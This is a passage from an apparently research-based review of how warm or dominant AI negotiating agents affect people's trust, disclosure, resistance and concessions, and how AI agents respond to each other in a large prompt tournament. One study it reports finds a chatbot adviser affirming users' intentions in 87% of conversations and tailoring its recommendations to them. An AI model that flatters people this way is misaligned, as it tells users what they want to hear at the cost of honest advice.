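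A friendly manner can help with strategic disclosure only if it changes what the speaker expects the listener to do. Take the earlier negotiation over price and payment date, in which the supplier gets 80 points if both sides keep quiet and 120 if both reveal their priorities. Suppose the supplier reveals that it is short of cash, and the retailer responds by taking the whole price concession while leaving payment at 30 days. The supplier, unable to wait, accepts and gets 60 points. Being open then gains it 40 points if the retailer reciprocates and loses it 20 if the retailer doesn't. If p is the probability that the retailer reciprocates, openness pays on average when

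40p > 20(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

If warmth from a human manager raised the supplier's estimate of p from 25% to 40%, and the same warmth from an AI raised it to 30%, the supplier would trust both more than before but confide only in the human. If the estimate had started at 50%, the supplier would have confided in either, with or without the warmth. A questionnaire could therefore show that people trust a warm AI more even though what they disclose stays the same.

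With an AI, p could plausibly be lower or higher. The supplier might suspect that the agent records everything for use at the next renewal, or that it has been instructed to push for the lowest possible price. Or the supplier might think that a program following a fixed policy is less opportunistic than an ambitious manager. The experiments on personal disclosure can't settle this, because none of them measured whether people reveal their priorities or their walk-away price (the worst deal they would accept) more readily to an AI opponent than to a human one, or whether warmth affects this.

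The closest study, by Yang and Nyarko, used an AI that was not an opponent. In January 2026, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by chat. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence about its interests and proposed a revised agreement. The revision took effect only if both sides accepted it, and 65 of 75 pairs did. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 cases and added terms on matters such as payment dates, help with transferring the domain and written assurances. People in these pairs were more satisfied with the final agreement than people who received no proposal (5.64 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale).

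This shows that people will talk about their interests to an AI when the price is already safe and the listener is neutral. It is weaker evidence that they revealed private information, since a model could suggest sensible payment dates for a domain sale without any. The experiment also had no human mediator for comparison and did not vary the AI's warmth. Still, it suggests that a firm that wants candour from its suppliers might learn more by limiting what its agent can do with their answers than by making the agent friendlier.

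### More trust, the same decision

A study of advice shows the gap between trust and behaviour most clearly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 of real money in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision by text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they had, and analysed 572 people, including the human advisers.

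People rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones, and their advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing. On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to no one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in giving between the AI and human advisers runs from about £8 less to £3 more with the AI, so the AI's large advantage in trust did not lead to a large increase in giving.

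Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that it was human, but restricting the analysis to those who did left the results for trust and donations unchanged. The advisers also differed in more than warmth. The AI wrote eight times as many words, offered more facts and explained its recommendations more often. It was also more agreeable, affirming what people intended to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who found their adviser agreeable were less likely to find it manipulative, whether it was a human or an AI.

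The extra trust may not have affected people's decisions because the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts when they named one, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. The study therefore doesn't prove that trust in an AI has no influence. But the recommendations were similar partly because of the AI's manner. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adjusted to the person and suggested much less. Accommodating people probably helped the AI earn their trust, and may also be why it didn't change their minds.

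## How people respond to a dominant AI

A dominant AI can irritate people, and one that makes tough offers usually gets more from them than one that makes fair offers. It is much less clear whether people react differently to a dominant AI than to an equally dominant person. Two sets of experiments comparing the two suggest that people resist unfavourable offers less when they come from an AI than from a person, but neither varied how forcefully the offers were worded.

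### Reactance and how researchers measure it

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. He proposed that people want to restore a freedom they believe they have, such as turning down a price, when someone threatens it. The most direct way is to do what the other side doesn't want. If the retailer's AI agent tells the box supplier, "You must confirm 92 cents today," the supplier might ask for 95 cents, delay signing or complain about the agent to colleagues, even if it had been about to accept.

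According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, Brehm argued that researchers could only infer reactance from such effects. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. They asked people to list their thoughts. Later researchers often used rating scales instead, which *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* recommends for large samples. The questions below come from *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial of health messages.

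| What the questions measure | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 4 | "The message tried to pressure me." |
| Anger | 4 | "This message makes me feel irritated." |
| Negative thoughts | 3 | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable." |

The reactance score is the average of the anger and negative-thought ratings. Threat to freedom has its own score because it is the cause of reactance, not part of it.

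A high reactance score doesn't show what people will do, since an irritated supplier may still sign. A refusal doesn't prove reactance either. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* points out that people who ignore a robot's instruction may not have noticed or understood it. In a negotiation, people may also refuse because they expect a better offer.

### Why an AI's pressure might provoke less, or more

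Pressure from an AI might provoke less reactance because no person is asserting rank. According to the Marketing Science Institute's *Can Robots Persuade People to Buy Products?*, people don't think artificial agents have goals or intentions. If so, a supplier who gives in to one loses money without being humiliated. *Can a Negotiator Build a Tough Impression Without Chatting?* (Liu, Vahidov and Saade, 2023) cites a 2014 study by Shank in which computer agents seemed less powerful than human ones, but not less good. An AI that seems less powerful might arouse less anger, but it might also win smaller concessions.

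On the other hand, people may think a machine has no right to give them orders. Babel et al. (2024) describe earlier research on robots that asked people to give way to them. Commands sometimes caused reactance, the urge to resist being told what to do, and people said they would rather comply with a human in the same position. That preference is self-reported, though, and people often misjudge what they would do.

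Research on consumers also suggests that people like machines to be subordinate. *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In one, 634 people saw a fitness robot presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor in a simulated online shop. The competitor made people feel most threatened and least dominant. They were most willing to buy the servant and least willing to buy the competitor.

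In another of these experiments, with 643 people, sarcastic humour made a servant AI much less appealing but hardly affected the appeal of a partner AI. People may therefore judge an AI's dominance against the role they expect it to play. An agent that introduces itself as the supplier's "assistant" and then issues an ultimatum could offend the supplier more than one that openly says it bargains for the retailer. However, Lee and Shen studied products that people might own, whereas a supplier doesn't choose the retailer's agent. Their experiments also had no human servant or competitor for comparison, so people might dislike sarcasm from a human servant just as much.

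Both predictions could be right, each about a different response. A supplier might find an AI's ultimatum less humiliating but also less legitimate than a manager's, and so feel less angry without being more willing to obey. It therefore helps to look separately at whether people concede, resist, retaliate or leave.

### Conceding

Tough offers from an AI win concessions, at least when people have no other partner. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), 190 people spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with an animated agent that supposedly represented another participant. Tough agents began by demanding nearly everything and then gave ground, while fair agents proposed balanced splits. The researchers also made each agent either nice or nasty, independently of its offers. If a participant complained that an offer was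 terrible, a nice agent apologized and asked which items mattered, while a nasty one insulted the participant's face.

Tough agents averaged 36.6 points and fair ones 32.0, while participants averaged 24.7 against tough agents and 30.0 against fair ones. Toughness therefore barely changed the total and mostly moved points from people to the agents. The agent's manner had no detectable effect on either side's score. Based on a calculation from the paper's figures, nastiness could have raised or lowered the agent's score by little more than one point.

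The human wedding caterer lost many customers by being hostile. Unlike those customers, these participants could keep bargaining and had nobody else to bargain with. That could explain the results even if people are no more forgiving of rudeness from a machine than from a human.

Liu and colleagues found that toughness also worked without words. They had students buy a laptop from a computer agent by exchanging offers, and analysed data from 361 students. Some agents opened with their best possible terms and others with terms worth 80% as much to them. Agents got a better deal with the higher opening, but how much better depended on the picture beside their offers. The table gives the gain in percentage points of the agent's best possible result.

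| Agent's picture | Gain from the higher opening offer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Woman | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Man | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Robot | 14.4 | 3.8 |

Only 46 people saw the robot picture, and although they yielded the most, the 2.5-point gap between the robot and the man could easily be chance. A picture also doesn't establish whether people thought a human or a program was making the offers. Part of the overall gain arose because agents that opened higher also held out for better terms during most of the negotiation, so they would have earned more even if their opening offers had no effect on people.

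A dominant tone of voice seems to matter less than tough offers. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Voice on Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mania, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), people bargained with a virtual phone salesman whose lines an actor had recorded in two voices, one low, clipped and slightly aggressive, the other higher and soothing. Among the 121 people who finished, the voice had no significant overall effect on the negotiation or on what people thought of it.

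The researchers found two differences when they divided participants by how they described themselves. With the dominant voice, the 53 competitive negotiators made fewer offers before the negotiation ended, and the 68 collaborative ones found the voice less fair. This is weak evidence, because these were two of 14 comparisons. If the voice had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least two would still be significant about 15% of the time. A separate group of 16 listeners also rated the dominant voice as much colder (3.1 against 5.8 on a nine-point scale), so any effect could come from its coldness rather than its dominance.

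In an experiment by Terada and colleagues, cited in *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), an animated agent used different kinds of politeness. It won larger concessions when it only hinted at what it wanted, so being blunt is not always the best way to win them. Friendly politeness led to fairer deals.

Experiments with assertive language-model negotiators are still rare. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports a user study in which people negotiated with AI agents that differed in agreeableness and extraversion. In a low-stakes negotiation, extraversion had the larger effects, including more negotiation points and more positive language, while agreeableness only moderately improved the overall tone. Extraverts tend to be warm as well as assertive, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of dominance alone.

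None of these experiments told some participants that their counterpart was human. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) compared human and AI counterparts in five studies of negotiations between firms and consumers, between firms, and between consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer than when a human had. If a retailer offers 92 cents, for instance, a supplier might ask a human manager for 96 cents but an AI for only 94. People thought the algorithm was more precise and knew the market better. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, but it weakened when the researchers cast doubt on the AI's infallibility.

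This seems to conflict with the finding that people make smaller offers to an AI, but players in those experiments were dividing a known sum, so market knowledge was irrelevant. When people are unsure what a fair price is, an AI's offer may seem informative. A supplier might then treat 92 cents as the going rate instead of an opening bid, even if the agent does nothing intimidating. Shen and Jin's result is a label effect, so it doesn't show whether forceful wording would strengthen an AI's offer more than a human's.

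*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) comes closer to measuring the difference in signal effects, with the generosity of an offer as the signal. Consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a human, but they responded more positively to a human when the offer was better than expected. The quality of the offer therefore mattered more when it came from a person. *Bad News?* explains this by proposing that people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offers, so they don't think it is being selfish when it offers little.

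If this carries over to negotiation, a tough AI should cause less resentment than a person making the same offers. But this advantage depends on people seeing no selfish intention behind the offers, and a supplier may well assume that the retailer told its agent to push prices down. The experiments on unfair offers in bargaining games described earlier gave mixed results, so people won't necessarily accept such offers from an AI.

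### Resisting

Machines can provoke reactance. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, had people program a washing machine while a robot advised them. When the robot phrased its advice threateningly, people felt more reactance and did more to reassert their freedom. They were angriest when the robot also expressed a goal that conflicted with theirs. Negotiators' goals always conflict to some extent, so a commanding AI may cause more anger as a negotiator than as an adviser.

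Blunt chatbots can also provoke reactance. Cox and colleagues had 158 people imagine that they were about to do something unhealthy or wasteful, such as ordering a burger and fries, and tell a chatbot about it. One version bluntly told them what to do and what not to do. Another politely suggested an alternative, and a third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself. The blunt version caused more reactance than the polite one and left people less willing to follow the advice. People found the polite version dull, which might matter more for a daily health app than for a contract renewal.

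The blunt chatbot's messages were also shorter than the polite ones and often gave no reason. A study of smart thermostats, *Don't touch that dial*, suggests that reasons matter. About 500 people responded to messages about changes to their thermostat's settings. The wording strongly affected how threatened they felt and had smaller effects on anger and negative thoughts. When the message explained the change, average anger fell from 1.77 to 1.49 and negative thoughts from 2.83 to 2.44. A firm AI negotiator might therefore avoid some resentment by explaining its limit, for example by saying that the retailer has capped its packaging budget.

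Neither the washing machine experiment nor the chatbot experiment compared a machine with a person. Some researchers have instead varied how human the machine seems. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), Ghazali and colleagues found that people felt more reactance towards a robot that moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling, especially if they felt involved in the task. Roubroeks and colleagues had earlier found more reactance when written advice came with a picture or film of a robot. If this pattern extended to real people, a dominant AI would provoke less reactance than a dominant person.

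But the pattern isn't consistent. According to Cox and colleagues' summary of *Pardon the rude robot*, Ghazali and colleagues found that commanding language caused more reactance when it appeared as text than when it came from a robot with social cues. The task and the strength of the language may explain the different results. Even the most expressive of these robots was obviously not a person, so they are a poor basis for predicting how people would respond to a real person.

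Comparing separate studies of humans and machines can't answer the question either. In *You Must Stay at Home!*, Krpan and Dolan found that government commands during the COVID-19 pandemic made people feel threatened and angry. Commands can therefore provoke reactance whether they come from humans or machines. But an order to stay at home during a pandemic differs from a chatbot's advice about lunch in many ways besides who gives it, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

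Merely telling people that an AI is involved doesn't seem to cause much reactance. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, researchers made some people aware that AI was behind applications such as navigation advice and social media filters. Average reactance was about 2.88 among these people and 2.81 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The type of application mattered more, with social media filters causing the most reactance. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of the AI label, but the researchers didn't tell the other group that a human was responsible. They also didn't vary how commanding the AI was, so the study can't show whether people resent an order more when it comes from a machine.

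### Retaliating

People may be more willing to deceive others after negotiating with a tough AI agent than after negotiating with a fair one. Mell and colleagues asked participants, before and after the negotiation over 20 items, which tactics they would let an AI agent use on their behalf. On a seven-point scale, willingness to use deceptive or manipulative tactics rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among people who had met a tough agent and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had met a fair one. These changes differed significantly from each other (p = 0.02), but only the fall was significant by itself (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.16 for the rise). The results therefore support the claim that fair agents made people more honest at least as well as the claim that tough agents made them more deceptive.

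The rise was clearer for outright misrepresentation. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives an increase from 3.63 to 4.09 after a tough agent and almost no change after a fair one. None of the agents had lied, so participants weren't copying a deception they had seen. The result remained when the researchers took participants' scores into account, so annoyance about losing doesn't explain it either. Whether the agent was nice or nasty made no reliable difference, so any increase in deception after a tough negotiation seems to come from the offers rather than the insults.

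Participants were choosing tactics for future negotiations with other people, so this isn't quite retaliation against the agent. They also only said what they would authorize, and nobody had to lie for money. Part of the change may be due to chance. People assigned to fair agents were slightly more willing to deceive beforehand, and such chance differences tend to shrink when researchers measure the same people again.

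The experiment also had no human comparison, and since the agents supposedly represented other participants, people may have felt that a person was treating them badly. Jahan and Mell, in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, describe the opponent as either human or AI and measure deception, but the other factor they vary is whether people share their webcam, not how tough the opponent is. In the small Osaka bargaining experiment, which is a more direct comparison, people reported more retaliation against humans than against the AI. But it didn't vary how dominant the opponent's manner was, so it only hints that an AI's toughness provokes less revenge.

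### Leaving

There is even less evidence on whether dominance drives people away. Mania and colleagues found that competitive negotiators made fewer offers to the salesman with the dominant voice, but this could mean either that they walked out sooner or that they reached a deal sooner, because the measure counts both. The analysis also leaves out 73 of the 194 people who began the experiment, because they didn't finish the negotiation or the questions afterwards. It would therefore miss anyone who quit because the dominant voice put them off.

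The studies that compare humans with AI measure whether people avoid a counterpart before it puts any pressure on them. In Erlei and colleagues' ultimatum game experiment, many people gave up money to bargain with a human instead of an AI, but the researchers did not vary how dominant the AI was. Lee and Shen found that consumers were less willing to buy an AI that presented itself as a competitor, although Dolan notes that highly motivated people sought out AI that challenged them. A few suppliers might also enjoy bargaining with a tough AI agent, but most would probably choose an easier one if they could.

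A tough agent could lose its advantage if even a modest number of people left. In the experiment by Mell and colleagues, tough agents earned about 14% more than fair ones from people who could not go elsewhere. If an agent earned nothing from those who left, that gain would disappear once toughness drove away about one in eight of the people who would have dealt with a fair agent.

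## What warmth and dominance do when AI agents negotiate with each other

In the largest set of negotiations between AI agents, warm agents reached more deals and so earned more on average, although they usually earned a little less from each deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal in some negotiations but not others. These results look much like those from negotiations between people, but they are weak evidence that AI agents respond to warmth as people do, because the warm agents differed from the cold ones in much more than their manner.

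### A tournament of prompts

The negotiations come from an online competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Participants, who ranged from novices to experienced negotiators, wrote prompts, or instructions telling a language model how to negotiate. Each prompt became one agent. Participants competed for prizes on four criteria: the value their agent claimed, the joint value it created, the impression it left on its counterparts and how quickly it reached agreement.

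All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers began every prompt by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. They also told every agent that it could walk away.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The table and chair negotiations were distributive, and the contract negotiations were integrative. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. That makes 64,262 negotiations (254 × 253) in the preliminary round and 115,836 (3 × 197 × 196) in the final round, for a total of 180,098.

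The first version of the paper reported about 120,000 negotiations, which is close to the number in the final round alone. The results below come from the July 2025 version, which covers both rounds. *PNAS* published the paper in June 2026.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One researcher scored a random fifth of the prompts by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

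MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the personalities people assigned to agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use whatever it learned by listening to get as much as it could from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression. It was both warm and dominant, a combination the buyers in the sugar-bowl experiment were never told to try.

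### What warmer and more dominant agents achieved

For each result, such as the points an agent earned, the researchers fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε

Here Y is the agent's result in one negotiation, and ε is everything the two scores don't explain. β₁ is the average difference in results between agents whose warmth scores differ by one point and whose dominance scores are the same. β₂ is the equivalent for dominance. To model whether the agents reached a deal, the researchers used a logistic version of the equation, which predicts a probability. They also accounted for each agent appearing in hundreds of negotiations, because otherwise the huge sample would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

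The coefficients in the table are the published ones multiplied by 50, so they compare agents half the scale apart. The dollar amounts are gains over the agent's best alternative, and "n.s." means the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

| Exercise | Average result per deal | 50 points warmer, all negotiations | 50 points warmer, deals only | 50 points more dominant, all negotiations | 50 points more dominant, deals only |
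|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | about $50 | +$6 | −$6 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$0.50 (n.s.) |
| Chair | about $40 | +$3 | −$1 (n.s.) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | about 2,145 points | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) | +28 |
| Rental contract | about 2,730 points | +226 | −90 | −17 (n.s.) | +10 (n.s.) |

In all four exercises, warmer agents reached significantly more deals and therefore did better overall. Dominance had no clear effect on the number of deals. According to the summary in the paper's first version, warm agents claimed less value in completed deals and dominant agents claimed more. The warmth result holds in three of the four exercises, but the dominance result is clear only for the chair, where 50 extra points of dominance raised the money earned per deal by about 10%. In the job contract, the gain was about 1%.

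Many competitors seem to have expected the opposite. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts were on average less warm and more dominant in the second.

These effects are averages and predict any single negotiation very poorly. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in how much value agents claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues found almost no sign that warmth worked differently in more dominant agents, so the effects of the two qualities seem to have been additive in this tournament.

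### More deals on worse terms

The rental contract shows how an agent can gain overall while earning less from each deal. A deal was worth about 5,460 joint points whether or not an agent was warm, and an impasse was worth 1,000 (500 to each side), so each extra deal added about 4,460. An agent 50 points warmer created about 520 more joint points per negotiation on average. Since its deals were no bigger, it must have closed more of them, about 12 more in every 100 negotiations.

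| | Typical agent | Agent 50 points warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations that end in a deal | 63% | 75% |
| Agent's points per deal | 2,730 | 2,640 |
| Agent's points per impasse | 500 | 500 |
| Average | 1,905 | 2,105 |

The 200-point gain is close to the 226 points that the regression gives directly.

The warm agent's advantage depends on how bad an impasse is. If the typical agent's alternative to a deal had been worth about 2,170 points instead of 500, and everyone had behaved as they did, the two agents would have earned the same on average. With an even better alternative, the warm agent would have done worse. A retailer with several good box suppliers, for example, has less to gain from avoiding an impasse than these agents did.

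Warm agents' lower earnings per deal don't establish that they are soft bargainers, because warmth may also let them close less valuable deals that cold agents lose. Suppose an easygoing counterpart will agree to terms worth 3,000 points to the agent, and a difficult one to terms worth 2,000. A cold agent offends the difficult counterpart and closes only the first deal, so it averages 3,000 points per deal. A warm agent closes both deals on those same terms and averages 2,500, without conceding anything extra to either counterpart. In the rental exercise, this effect could account for the whole 90-point drop if the extra deals were worth about 2,170 points each. Real concessions could also account for it, and the published averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

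Warm wording also cost human buyers money when they bargained over a sugar bowl or a used phone. The AI results look similar for the table but not for the chair.

### Good impressions came from deals

After each negotiation, the agents rated their counterparts on a standard questionnaire about subjective value. Warm agents got better ratings, almost entirely because they reached more deals. In the chair exercise, 50 extra points of warmth raised the average rating by about 0.25 across all negotiations and by only 0.01 among those that ended in a deal.

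The GPT-4o-mini agents gave almost the same rating after every deal, so their ratings in effect indicated whether they had reached one. Ratings for completed chair deals averaged about 5.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.15, while the overall average implies a rating of about 3.4 after an impasse.

The other side's manner seems to affect people's ratings much more than AI agents' ratings. The students who sold mobile phones to a scripted buyer rated it far lower when it expressed anger than when it expressed happiness, although its offers were identical. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and situations differ. But if a friendly manner barely changes how an AI agent rates a completed deal, the agent is a poor substitute for a person in research on how negotiators feel about each other.

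### Who was responding to what

A warm prompt changes what an agent says, and it may also change what the agent accepts. An agent told to build rapport and look after the other side's needs will probably accept deals more often. Its deal rate would then rise even if its counterparts ignored its tone. The tournament results therefore combine counterparts' responses to warmth with changes in the agent's own behaviour. Counterparts did walk away from "The Art of the Deal", but they may have been responding to its demands rather than its rudeness.

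The way the researchers scored the prompts makes this problem worse. In their instructions to GPT-4.5, they listed setting anchors (opening offers meant to pull the final price towards them) and using one's alternatives as examples of dominance, and included advice on leaving the counterpart satisfied among the examples of warmth. A prompt could therefore get a high dominance score for recommending an ambitious opening offer in mild language. Some of the experiments on people avoid this problem by having a scripted counterpart make the same offers in every condition, and researchers could do the same with two AI agents.

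The warmth and dominance scores reflect differences in language. An agent 50 points warmer asked about 0.2 more questions and expressed thanks about 0.15 more times per message. An agent 50 points more dominant expressed thanks about 0.15 fewer times per message, and its negotiations ran about two messages longer.

The researchers did not assign warmth at random. Every agent faced the same opponents, so differences in opponents can't explain the results. But someone who writes a careful prompt about empathy may also write careful instructions about preparing, tracking the other side's priorities and knowing when to settle. The regression adjusts only for dominance, not for these other instructions. Randomly adding or removing a few friendly sentences in a fixed set of prompts would give a much better estimate of warmth's effect.

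The regression also fits a straight line through the whole range of warmth, so the line would slope upwards even if ruthless agents lost many deals while friendly and neutral ones did equally well. Roughly the same pattern appeared with the human wedding caterer. If it holds for AI agents too, a company whose agent is already civil might gain nothing by making it friendlier.

Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. This matches the finding that anger wins concessions mainly from people who can't go elsewhere. It is doubtful that AI agents take such differences in power into account. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted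 to the situation and to their opponent, while the models settled on extreme positions regardless of how much leverage they had. If so, being in a weak position might not make an AI agent more likely to yield to pressure from a strong counterpart, although it should make a person more likely to.

### The missing step from openness to joint gains

When two agents in the tournament reached a deal, the warmth of either made no significant difference to the deal's joint value. Between people, warmth should increase the joint value of integrative deals by making it safer to reveal priorities. Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents created more value, but this is again because they reached more deals.

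The job contract left little room for any other result. Its completed deals averaged about 4,290 joint points, with a standard deviation of 87, or 2%. Agents either nearly always found about the same good trade or nearly always stopped at about the same compromise. The spread was somewhat larger in the rental contract, at about 5%.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study of AI negotiators, suggests that openness might not have helped anyway. When agents were told what their counterpart valued, they understood it early and accurately, but they did not reliably get better deals. They responded to the counterpart's wishes without asking for something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When the researchers required agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession,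 individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements became no more efficient.

For example, two such agents might be negotiating the box contract. The retailer's friendly agent asks whether early payment would help, and the supplier's agent says yes. The retailer's agent then offers payment in ten days without asking for a lower price in return, so it doesn't use the information its warmth produced to make a trade. A person who knew that the supplier was short of cash would probably do better, so a study of AI agents could underestimate how much warmth helps people in integrative negotiations.

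### What the human ratings support

People also negotiated with the tournament's agents. The first version of the paper reports that 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations and filled in the subjective value questionnaire after each one. Because human and AI ratings correlated at 0.54, the researchers suggested that their findings about warmth generalize to negotiations between people and AI.

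A correlation of 0.54 suggests that people and AI agents broadly agree about which negotiations went well, with one set of ratings accounting for about 29% of the variation in the other. Some of that agreement is probably trivial. Most people, like the AI agents, prefer a deal to an impasse, and that alone would make the ratings correlate.

The correlation also doesn't measure how strongly people respond to warmth. If people rated warm agents a full point higher than cold ones, and AI agents rated them a tenth of a point higher, the two sets of ratings could still correlate perfectly, because a correlation measures whether two things rise and fall together, not by how much. And agreement between ratings doesn't show whether people concede more to a warm agent, share more information with it or negotiate with it for longer.

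Researchers can't use these data to compare how people respond to human and AI counterparts, because no participant faced a counterpart described as human. They could estimate only the second bracket of the formula, Y(AI, warm) − Y(AI, cold), by relating people's behaviour to the warmth of the agent they faced. Even that estimate would be imprecise for individual agents. The researchers wanted at least 100 human negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking, but 1,550 negotiations spread over 197 agents is about eight each.

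The July 2025 version uses a different check. The researchers gave a model transcripts from a separate study of human-human and human-AI pairs and asked it to fill in the questionnaire as a human participant in each conversation. Its answers correlated with the participants' own at 0.576 across 228 cases. This test is cleaner because the model and the person judged the same conversation. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the patterns in their AI-AI negotiations probably reflect psychological dynamics that would also appear among people.

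That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows, because predicting how a person feels is a different ability from behaving as that person would. A model might correctly predict that a supplier would resent being told to confirm 92 cents today, yet still confirm when playing the supplier. The same version of the paper is more careful elsewhere, listing the restriction to AI-AI negotiations as a limitation and proposing an experiment that randomly assigns people to human or AI counterparts.

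### Whether AI agents push back

When people negotiate, being cold or applying pressure is risky because the other side may refuse, retaliate or leave. Negotiations between AI agents carry the same risk only if the agents push back in similar circumstances. Two experiments with simpler games suggest that AI agents may push back too much or too little.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,017 people in a game about punishing unfairness. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. For three of them, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the odds of punishing were between 12 and 45 times as high. If a person had a 30% chance of punishing, odds 12 times as high would mean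 a chance of about 84%.

The models also punished differently from people. People became gradually more likely to punish as the division became more unequal, and less likely as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high through 20–10. Cost affected their punishment less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The models built to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost and so somewhat closer to people.

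An AI supplier that behaved like this would object about as strongly to an offer slightly below a fair price as to an insulting one. A dominant agent facing such suppliers would lose many deals it could have closed with people, and the researchers would overestimate the risk of dominance. But observers in this game judged someone else's conduct in a single round, while a negotiator defends its own interests and can make a counteroffer.

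The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. People and models both punished more when asked to report their emotions, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. AI negotiators might therefore push back more if they are asked to report their feelings during the talks.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that AI agents reacted much less in a repeated public goods game, in which each of four players could put up to 20 tokens a round into a common pot. In the human data, people began by contributing about half their tokens and then gave 0.91 fewer in each successive round. A common explanation is that people contribute less when others contribute little, which is a mild form of retaliation. The AI agents ran on versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, and their average contributions rose slightly at every model size,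 by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

Teo concludes that the agents pick a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and then hold it without learning from what the other players do. This may be right, but their cooperation would also stay steady if they had nothing to retaliate against. The four players in a group were copies of the same model with the same settings, whereas human groups usually include a few people who contribute little and provoke the rest. The largest model reciprocated when Teo told it directly how much the others had contributed on average, raising its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, which is about what cooperative people do.

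Teo also ran a version in which players could pay to punish each other. This option increases cooperation among people, but it had little effect on cooperation among the agents. The agents punished players who had contributed, which is hard to describe as retaliation.

The two experiments used different models and different games, so they don't contradict each other. An AI agent seems to react strongly when it is shown an unfair act and asked to judge it, and weakly when it has to notice a pattern over several rounds. The tournament's negotiations lasted between about 7 and 20 messages on average, and agents had no memory of a counterpart from one negotiation to the next. An agent could walk away from a ruthless counterpart during a negotiation but could not retaliate in a later one. A human supplier who feels bullied in this year's renewal can charge more next year or drop the retailer.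 The tournament therefore leaves out some of the disadvantages of dominance between people who deal with each other repeatedly.

### Different models, different negotiators

GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, and it isn't obvious how a better model would change the results. A stronger agent might ignore a friendly tone and respond only to the offers. Or it might make better use of what a friendly counterpart reveals, and warmth would then enlarge the deals, as it is supposed to do between people.

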